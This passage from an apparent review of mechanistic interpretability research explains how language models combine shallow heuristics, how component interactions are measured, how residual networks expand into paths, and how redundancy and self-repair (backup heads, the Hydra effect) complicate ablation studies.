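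The researchers suggest that models tend to add several shallow circuits together because this takes fewer steps than building a deep one. Wrong votes also have little effect after the softmax. In the invented example, each of the twelve closest competing answers has two-thirds of the top answer's logit but a twentieth of its probability.

Their results also show that the circuit for the Mary-and-John task is incomplete. Wang and colleagues measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John", and anything that raises all names equally cancels out of this difference. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name, but not how it determines that a name should come next. Similarly, comparing only 158 with 168 would miss the rules for 150 to 180 and for numbers ending in 8, which raise both.

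### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Researchers can also study how a model combines cues without looking inside it. They guess which cues the model uses, fit a weighted sum of those cues to its outputs, and test how well the sum predicts new outputs. The fitted sum is called a surrogate model. Geneticists do something similar with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up many small genetic effects.

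Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, fitted surrogates to questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and masses, in metric and imperial units. The correct answer depends on a single number, the difference between the two quantities on a logarithmic scale:

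margin = [log(110) − log(1.2)] + [log(0.01) − log(1)] ≈ −0.04

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units, expressed in metres. A negative margin means that the second quantity is larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large in either direction, and accuracy dropped sharply near zero. This pattern alone is weak evidence about the method, because a model that converted the units imprecisely would also fail when the quantities were close.

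The surrogates are more informative. The researchers measured a model's preference as the average log-probability per token of one answer minus that of the other. They fitted each surrogate on 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others. The table shows the share of variance in the preference that each surrogate explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Near-ties are questions with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

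| Cues in the surrogate | All questions | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Number and unit differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The exact differences in number and unit add up to the margin, but a surrogate that uses them explains 6% of the variance on near-ties. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explain 76%. The model's preference therefore follows the direction of each difference much more closely than its size.

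When two nearly equal quantities have different units, the two crude cues always conflict, because the larger unit must come with the smaller number. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the number cue favours 110 cm and the unit cue favours 1.2 m. The two-cue surrogate can then predict only that the model leans towards the cue with more weight, and it usually does. The full set of cues does worse than these two on near-ties, perhaps because the researchers fitted it to all questions and its extra weights suit the easy ones.

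The pattern held in other models. In five base models and one instruction-tuned model tested on metric lengths, the heuristic cues explained 57% to 72% of the variance that the exact margin left unexplained.

To test whether the model uses these cues internally, Sasaki and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the second unit. They trained one set of 512 directions to carry the number difference and another to carry the unit difference. They then replaced the values along these directions with values from two other prompts, one for each set. Suppose the numbers in one of these prompts favour the first quantity by 2 on the logarithmic scale (100 against 1), while the units in the other favour the second quantity by 3 (millimetres against metres). The total is −1, so the model should choose the second quantity in its original question. Qwen3-4B-Base made the predicted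 choice 88% of the time with the intervention at layer 8 and 94% at layer 16, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions trained to carry the two quantities in a common unit did worse at every layer reported, as did directions for the raw numbers and units.

This test supports the view that the model compares numbers and units separately over the view that it converts to a common unit. It doesn't support the claim that the comparisons are crude, because the researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two exact differences, so a model that computed both differences precisely and added them would also pass. The evidence for crude cues comes from the surrogates.

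Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that neither method identifies a unique mechanism. Their surrogates are linear and may miss interactions between cues. Their interventions do not show which heads or neurons carry out the comparison. Their main analyses cover only models that answer immediately. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often converted the units in writing before it answered, although on easy questions it might just note that one quantity was far larger.

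### Where addition fails

The contributions of a network's components stop adding up in several places. One is the rescaling of the residual stream just before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has two entries, 3 and 4, the rescaling divides it by its length, 5, and a token's logit is the first entry of the result, 0.6. A component that wrote only the 4 contributed nothing directly to this logit, but without it the stream has length 3 and the logit rises to 1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the calculated contribution of every head in GPT-2 small with the measured effect of removing that head's direct path. On average, the two differed by about half the size of the measured effect. The calculated contributions became exact only in a version of the model trained to work without the rescaling.

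Neurons and attention heads also keep the effects of heuristics from simply adding up. If a neuron responds only when its input exceeds 1, two heuristics that each supply 0.6 will activate it together but not alone. An attention head multiplies the weight it gives a token by the information it takes from that token. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a network that computes *x*² by multiplying two copies of *x*. If *x* is 3, raising only one copy by 1 adds 3 to the output, but raising both adds 7.

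Heuristics can also feed other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that read only the words "plays the sport of" but raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. They suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the player onto those words. When they blocked attention from those words to the player's name, the head raised the same list of sports for every player. They expect larger models to contain more sophisticated circuits of this kind. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined 36 pairs of heads, each with one head that helps detect the repeated name and one that turns attention away from it. In every pair, removing either head reduced the other's effect.

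### Measuring interactions

The usual test removes two components separately and then together. If Δ is the change in some measure of the model's output, the interaction is

I(*i*, *j*) = Δ(*i*, *j*) − Δ(*i*) − Δ(*j*)

A positive value indicates synergy, meaning that the two do more together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value indicates redundancy.

Whether two rules appear to interact depends on whether their effects are measured in logits or probabilities. In the invented example with three rules, removing the rule for numbers ending in 8 lowers the logit of 158 by 3, removing the rule for 155 to 165 also lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is zero. The same removals lower the probability of 158 by 0.43, 0.41 and 0.49, which gives an interaction of −0.36 and makes the rules look strongly redundant, even though their effects on the logit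 add exactly.

Measured interactions in language models range from negligible to large. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of the most important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The total interaction on each prompt correlated only weakly with what the single-neuron effects miss (0.20 and 0.18), so the paper treats simple addition as a good first approximation. This does not rule out interactions among three or more neurons. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removed heads and important MLP neurons from several medical language models. In one of them, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but this is a single measurement that nobody has repeated. Interactions can be much larger in a group of redundant components. For eleven heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, some of which act as backups for others, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026)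 reports a joint effect of 1.30 against a sum of 0.67. The effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections by how they combine. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately. Two experiments together distinguish the three types. Corrupting one input in a normal run disrupts an AND gate but not an OR gate, while restoring one input in a corrupted run recovers the output of an OR gate but not an AND gate. Both experiments detect an ADDER gate.

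In GPT-2 small, removing two inputs to an ADDER gate did significantly more damage than removing one, as expected. ADDER gates also contributed significantly more to the output than AND or OR gates. OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates typically joined heads with different jobs. It is unclear how common each type is, because the counts depended heavily on the method the researchers used to find the circuit.

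Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 100 components have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this by removing random subsets of a model's parts and fitting a surrogate, made of many small decision trees, to the outputs. A tree that checks for one part and then another can represent an effect that needs both. The method relies on a pattern they found in two tasks. When a combination had one of the largest effects, so did more than 80% of the smaller combinations made by dropping one member. On long texts and on images with captions, the trees' predictions kept improving with more data, while those of a purely additive surrogate levelled off.

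Butler and colleagues then removed sets of attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect of removing heads in later layers than in early ones. When they used the surrogates to decide which heads to keep, the trees preserved more accuracy than the additive surrogate. Accuracy is all-or-nothing for each question, so part of the interaction may come from the scale, as in the example with probabilities.

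The effects of sparse-autoencoder features may add up better than those of arbitrary directions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed or kept random subsets of these features in 18 pairings of model and behaviour. In every case, a sum of individual effects described the results better for the learned features than for a rotated set of directions covering the same activity. Adding terms for pairs of features also improved predictions about new combinations of features in all 18 cases.

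The amount of interaction also depends on how researchers train the features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once, in a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total size of the neuron's inputs. Keeping only the strongest feature at every neuron preserved about 10% of what the full set of features achieved. Adding a penalty for interactions during training raised the strongest feature's share to 60%, and the dictionary still rebuilt the network's activity almost as well. With a penalty in that range, the strongest feature alone preserved 63%. Some of the interaction in the original dictionary therefore came from the choice of features, and a different choice made the same network look more additive.

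## Residual networks as sums over many short paths

When one heuristic feeds another, their contributions no longer simply add up. One response is to treat each chain of components as a separate contribution, so that the network becomes a longer sum with one term for every path from input to output. Skip connections make this possible by adding a layer's input to its output, and a transformer's residual stream is a long series of them. The idea of expanding a network into paths comes from work on residual networks (ResNets), which classify images.

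### Eight paths through three blocks

A residual network is a stack of blocks, each made of a few layers with a skip connection around them. Block *i* computes *y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁ + *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₋₁). Substituting each block into the next gives, for three blocks,

*y*₃ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)) + *f*₃(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)))

If each block simply multiplies its input by a matrix *A*ᵢ, the brackets multiply out into eight terms:

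*y*₃ = *y*₀ + *A*₁*y*₀ + *A*₂*y*₀ + *A*₃*y*₀ + *A*₂*A*₁*y*₀ + *A*₃*A*₁*y*₀ + *A*₃*A*₂*y*₀ + *A*₃*A*₂*A*₁*y*₀

Each term corresponds to a path that goes either through or around each block. One path goes around all three blocks, three paths go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. If the matrices are the numbers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 1.98 times the input. The path around all the blocks contributes 1 of this, the paths through one block 0.8, the paths through two blocks 0.17, and the path through all three 0.01. Long paths contribute little here because they multiply several small numbers together.

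Every extra block doubles the number of paths, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths. The number that go through exactly *k* blocks is the binomial coefficient "*n* choose *k*", which is largest near *n*/2. A network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion paths, and more than 95% of them go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

### Deleting and reordering layers

This picture comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie's *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They trained a 54-block residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and damaged it in various ways. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections.

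Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network, while leaving its skip connection in place, usually made no noticeable difference. Removing one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution did only modest damage. Any deletion breaks the VGG network's only path, while the residual network keeps half of its paths when it loses a block.

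The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. After ten deletions, only about one path in a thousand survived, and the network misclassified roughly 20% of images, compared with about 6% when intact. Twenty deletions did severe damage. The error also rose gradually as Veit and colleagues shuffled the blocks more by swapping random pairs, which puts some late processing before early processing and creates paths that never existed in training.

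Deleting blocks mostly removes long paths, because a long path is more likely to go through one of the deleted blocks. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, compared with 10% of the paths through ten blocks and 0.04% of the paths through 27, the most common length. If the network relied mainly on paths of about the most common length, ten deletions should have ruined its performance.

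To find out which path lengths matter in training, the researchers measured the gradient, the signal that flows backwards from the output and determines how each weight should change. They sent it back along randomly chosen single paths, 1,000 for each length, and found that its size shrank exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that its path lengths matched this range, its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network. The difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore doesn't need the long paths, but the experiment doesn't show how much a finished network uses them.

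### How far the network is an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged or put to a vote. Its accuracy changes smoothly as models are added or removed. Veit and colleagues found the same property in residual networks, though they say these networks "are not strict ensembles".

The members of an ordinary ensemble have separate weights, but the 18 quadrillion paths here share 54 blocks, so changing one block changes half of the paths. Training adjusts all the paths together to reduce a single error, so some may learn to correct others. Veit and colleagues tested for this dependence by training a network with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks at each step and so pushes the paths to work separately. Deleting blocks harmed this network only slightly less than the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary network's blocks already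 depended little on one another. However, later layers can compensate for missing ones, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that a deleted block was doing little.

A more basic problem is that real blocks are not linear, so *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)) does not split into a part from *y*₀ and a part from *f*₁(*y*₀). In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that the output of a real residual network splits exactly into only one term per block, plus one for the input. The full set of 2ⁿ separate terms exists for linear networks and for the gradient, and Veit and colleagues measured the gradient. The 2ⁿ paths of an image classifier therefore can't be extracted and run as separate small classifiers.

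### Paths through an attention-only transformer

Elhage and colleagues found a kind of transformer in which the expansion is exact. They trained models of one and two layers that contain attention heads but no MLPs, and left normalization out of the analysis. Each head *h* has an attention pattern *A*ʰ, the table of its attention weights, and a fixed matrix *W*ₕ, which determines what the head copies. The pattern is a nonlinear function of the text. But if we run the model once, record the patterns and hold them fixed on a second run, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Write *e*ⱼ for the vector of the token at position *j* and *U* for the unembedding. The logits at position *i* of a two-layer model are then

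logits(*i*) = *e*ᵢ*U* + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ʰ(*i*, *j*) *e*ⱼ*W*ₕ*U* + Σ₍g,h₎ Σⱼ (*A*ʰ*A*ᵍ)(*i*, *j*) *e*ⱼ*W*g*W*ₕ*U*

where the last sum covers every pair of a first-layer head *g* and a second-layer head *h*.

The first term is the direct path, which goes through no layer. It can use only the current token, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The second term contains the paths through one head. Each head can learn patterns that link an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the logit for "mind". How strongly the head attends to "keep" depends on "keep" and the current token, while its effect on the output depends on "keep" and the next token. A head that raises the logits for both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise them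 for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found these predicted errors in the weights.

The third term contains the paths through two heads, in which the second head passes on what the first one copied. The researchers call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and copying matrix. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

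To measure the terms, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and ran the model again without adding any head's output to the stream, which leaves only the direct path. They saved the outputs the heads would have added. On the next run they added those saved outputs, which adds the paths through one head, and saved the heads' new outputs. Repeating the step adds the paths through two heads. The drop in loss at each step is the contribution of paths of that length. In the two-layer model, the direct path and the paths through single heads, especially heads in the second layer, accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and the paths through two heads contributed little. They expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

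The same model nevertheless depends heavily on cooperation between its layers. Some second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier and the current token is "Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its score. It finds "Potter" by matching "Harry" against the token before each earlier position, which is possible because a first-layer head copies information about every token one position forward. This cooperation determines the attention pattern, which the expansion holds fixed, so a sum dominated by short paths can hide a two-step algorithm. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error that had concealed some of this cooperation. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens.

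Even the one-layer model is hard to understand as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's table of effects on the next token has roughly 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compare understanding the model to understanding a large database, in which nothing is mysterious but there is too much to hold in mind.

### MLPs and the number of terms

Standard transformers also have MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Because a neuron may respond to two inputs together but to neither alone, there is no fixed rule for dividing its response among paths, even when the attention patterns are frozen. Elhage and colleagues could expand the input to the first MLP and the direct effect of the last one on the logits, but not the chain of MLPs in between.

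The number of terms also grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads and a skip connection in each layer, a path has 13 options at each one. Two layers give 169 paths, and the 12 layers of GPT-2 small give about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs. The expansion is still manageable near the input, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits GPT-2's first attention layer into interpretable terms without running the model.

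Describing the connections between blocks instead of whole paths can shorten the description of a network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a two-layer transformer with MLPs. Each of its four blocks, and the output, receives one connection from the input and one from every earlier block, which makes 15 connections. That is only one fewer than the 16 paths, but a model with 24 blocks would have 325 connections and nearly 17 million paths. However, each connection carries the combined signal of all the paths that reach it, so this description doesn't distinguish between those paths.

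### Freezing and series expansions

Another way around the nonlinearities is to freeze them too. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so once we fix which neurons are on, the whole MLP is linear and the path expansion is exact for that input. Attribution graphs freeze a model in a similar way. However, the result may apply to very few inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sampled 220,738 inputs to a small two-layer transformer and found 67,313 different on–off patterns in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second, so an explanation that fixes one pattern in the second MLP would cover one or two of the samples on average.

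Freezing also lets researchers measure groups of paths without listing every path. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) replaces each layer with its linear response to small changes and sorts the paths into four groups: those that go through no layer, only attention, only MLPs, or both. It finds each group's total effect by switching off the attention layers, the MLPs, or both, then adding and subtracting the results. For example, the effect of the paths through both is the full effect, minus the effect without attention, minus the effect without MLPs, plus the effect without either. This takes four measurements at any depth, but it doesn't give the effects of individual paths.

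A series expansion keeps the nonlinear blocks and approximates how they respond to one another. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block *F*ᵢ by a scale λ and expand the network as

*R*(*z*) = *z* + λ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*z*) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *F*′ⱼ(*z*)*F*ᵢ(*z*) + …

Each term in the first sum is one block acting alone on the input. In the second, *F*′ⱼ(*z*) is the derivative of block *j*, so each term is the later block's response to a small change made by the earlier one. Later terms involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret.

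The number of terms of order *k* grows roughly as *nᵏ*/*k*!. Dherin and Munn use this growth to explain why very deep networks are unstable without normalization. Setting λ = 1/*n* cancels the growth with depth, so the terms of order *k* together shrink like 1/*k*!. With this scale, they trained a 1,000-layer network without normalization to 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The larger scale 1/√*n*, which shrinks long paths less, gave 86.8%, compared with 88.3% for a network with normalization. They suggest that 1/*n* may suppress the higher-order terms too much. If so, longer paths also contribute to a deep network's accuracy.

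Chen, Xu and colleagues developed series expansions for interpreting language models. When a block receives a sum *a* + *b*, their method rewrites *f*(*a* + *b*) as a weighted average of *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), or of Taylor series around those two points, plus a remainder. Repeating this through the network gives 2ⁿ paths and a final remainder. The equation always holds because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. The paths explain the output only if the remainder is small, and adding more terms to the series does not guarantee that. In tests on several GPT models, the logits from some expansions pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones. The expansion depends on the chosen points and weights, so it isn't unique.

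Researchers can evaluate these paths on the whole vocabulary without any text. Chen and colleagues used paths that avoid attention to tabulate which tokens a model favours after each token. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had further training to behave well. On a standard test of toxic output, the original scored 21.25 and the chat model scored 0, but the table's probability for toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. When given strongly toxic prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. This fits the view that the training hid the toxic associations without removing them, though a table that leaves out attention cannot show how the chat model responds to context.

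Identifying a head's role from its paths doesn't establish that the role matters. The researchers identified four heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B from the three-token phrases on their paths, then removed each head. The logits fell in every case, but the drops ranged from 0.157 to only 0.0001.

### Pruning the sum

The remaining option is to write out the terms and discard most of them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLPs, with one variable for each path. The method first replaces normalization with a linear operation, which works for only some models. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the full program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model.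 Pruning reduces both to the same three lines, which count the characters and use the counts as scores. The method avoids writing out the full program by alternating between expanding a stage and pruning it. A pruned program is accepted if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained models on short strings and tested them on strings up to three times as long. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they found models that handled the longer strings, and they extracted short programs from these models. They did the same for 9 of the 14 models that handled longer strings in simple formal languages. The method failed on models that could not handle the longer strings, and the researchers suggest that some of these models may rely on heuristics that no short program describes. Pruning paths therefore works best on networks that have learned an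 algorithm, and has so far explained little about networks that rely on many heuristics.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model trained on ordinary text, where the heuristics are easy to see. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", though its direct path ranks "Mrs" first, its attention path "ely" and its MLP path "ATION". It predicts "E" because all three of these main paths give it a fairly high score. To look inside the paths, the paper replaces the MLP with a transcoder and multiplies out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

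Large weights in this expansion can be misleading. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights seem to be side effects of squeezing many connections through a stream with only 256 dimensions, and other paths usually outweigh them. Ranking the weights by how much they change the model's output works better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. However, the number of weights that help the model's predictions exceeds the number of parameters in the original network, so the pruned sum is still longer than the network it explains.

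## Redundancy and self-repair

Pruning keeps a part of a network if removing that part changes the output. The test fails when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone has no visible effect.

### Two components, either of which suffices

Suppose a model answers correctly as long as component A or component B is working. It scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Components removed | Score |
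|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

If two components can each produce a behaviour without the other, an experiment that removes one component at a time gives both an importance of zero. A researcher who then deleted every component with zero importance would destroy the behaviour. A researcher who instead deleted components one by one, retesting after each deletion, would keep whichever of the two they tested last and might mistake it for the whole mechanism.

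The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a more sensible answer. It removes the components in every possible order, records how far the score drops as each one goes, and averages the drops. If A goes first, removing it costs nothing and removing B then costs 1. If B goes first, the costs swap. Each component therefore gets ½. For *n* components, the value of component *i* is

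φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is the score when only the components in *S* remain, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

If the model needed both A and B, each would again have a Shapley value of ½, although removing either would now destroy the behaviour. Shapley values also can't distinguish two components that are always active from a main component with a backup that acts only when the main one fails, because the four scores in the table are the same in both cases. In a large network, researchers can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of the sets of components.

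### Direct and total effects

Telling a backup from an active duplicate requires looking at what each component writes. A component's direct effect is the change in the network's output when that component changes and the outputs of all other components are held fixed. Its total effect is the change when later components also change in response.

Suppose A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. B adds nothing while A's output is present in the residual stream, and adds 2 when it is missing. Removing A has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

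self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Removing a head can also lower the logit by more than its direct contribution, as with an early head that mainly supplies information to later ones.

A total effect of zero does not prove that a backup exists, because a later component may be cancelling A's contribution. If a later component C subtracts 2 whenever A adds 2, removing A also removes the subtraction, and the logit doesn't change. The right answer then gets 0 with or without A, whereas with a backup it gets 2 either way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call the cancelling pattern erasure, and they found both patterns in the same model.

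### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They called the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the logits "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names about equally, one mostly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

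*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured the handover on its own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so their extra contribution had helped maintain it.

Another part of the repair comes from two heads that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict, which in the intact model is the right name. Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so they subtract less from the name's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

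McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. Both responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

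Whole layers are large units and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They removed each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They tested several model families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes the logit of the correct token rose after the removal. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost no help in predicting the effect of removing the head.

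### Repair without a repairer

Some of this repair involves no later head or neuron. It comes from the final normalization, the rescaling just before the unembedding. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually shrinks the scaling factor from *S* to *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · Δdirect

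Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 directly, and removing it shrinks the scale factor so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, and the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

On average across many layers, this rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide, because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a stable average. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they set the output to zero.

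They traced much of the remaining repair in the last MLP to a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most on a given token restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For the head they examined in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

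### Newer and larger models

Repair may weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Mary-and-John task. They removed the heads that copy the name and divided the response into three parts, which together account for the repair almost exactly: weaker subtraction by the heads that suppress the name, changes in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and the effect of the final normalization.

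Removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits left the smallest model's lead 0.05 logits above normal, but cut the largest model's lead by 0.38. This is partly because the small model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its lead, while those in the largest model subtract about 0.2.

In a separate test on new prompts, the researchers removed about 0.8 logits, then held some heads at their ordinary outputs so that they could not respond.

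| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost, backups held | Lead lost, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means that the damaged model favoured the right name more than the intact one did. The largest model still has backups, since holding them fixed increased the loss by another 0.30 logits, but the net change across all its remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel among these heads, though they did not test this. They found the same overall trend when they stored the name-copying heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads. All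 this evidence comes from one task with templated prompts.

Layers also correct each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing that output sometimes led the next layer to write in the missing direction, which looks like self-repair.

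Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a reaction to damage is a connection that was there all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set those neurons to various points between their activation on a true statement and on a matching false one, and measured how much other components contributed at each point. Within that range, the relationship was close to a straight line:

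contribution = *own* + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. A component with a negative γ, called a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive γ. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads in the Mary-and-John circuit followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

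The straight line is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal disappears, but it doesn't show that every backup works only by opposing the right answer less. A head with *own* = 1 and γ = −0.9 contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint. It fits the definition of a counterweight, but it never opposes the right answer, and most researchers would call it a backup.

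### Why models repair themselves

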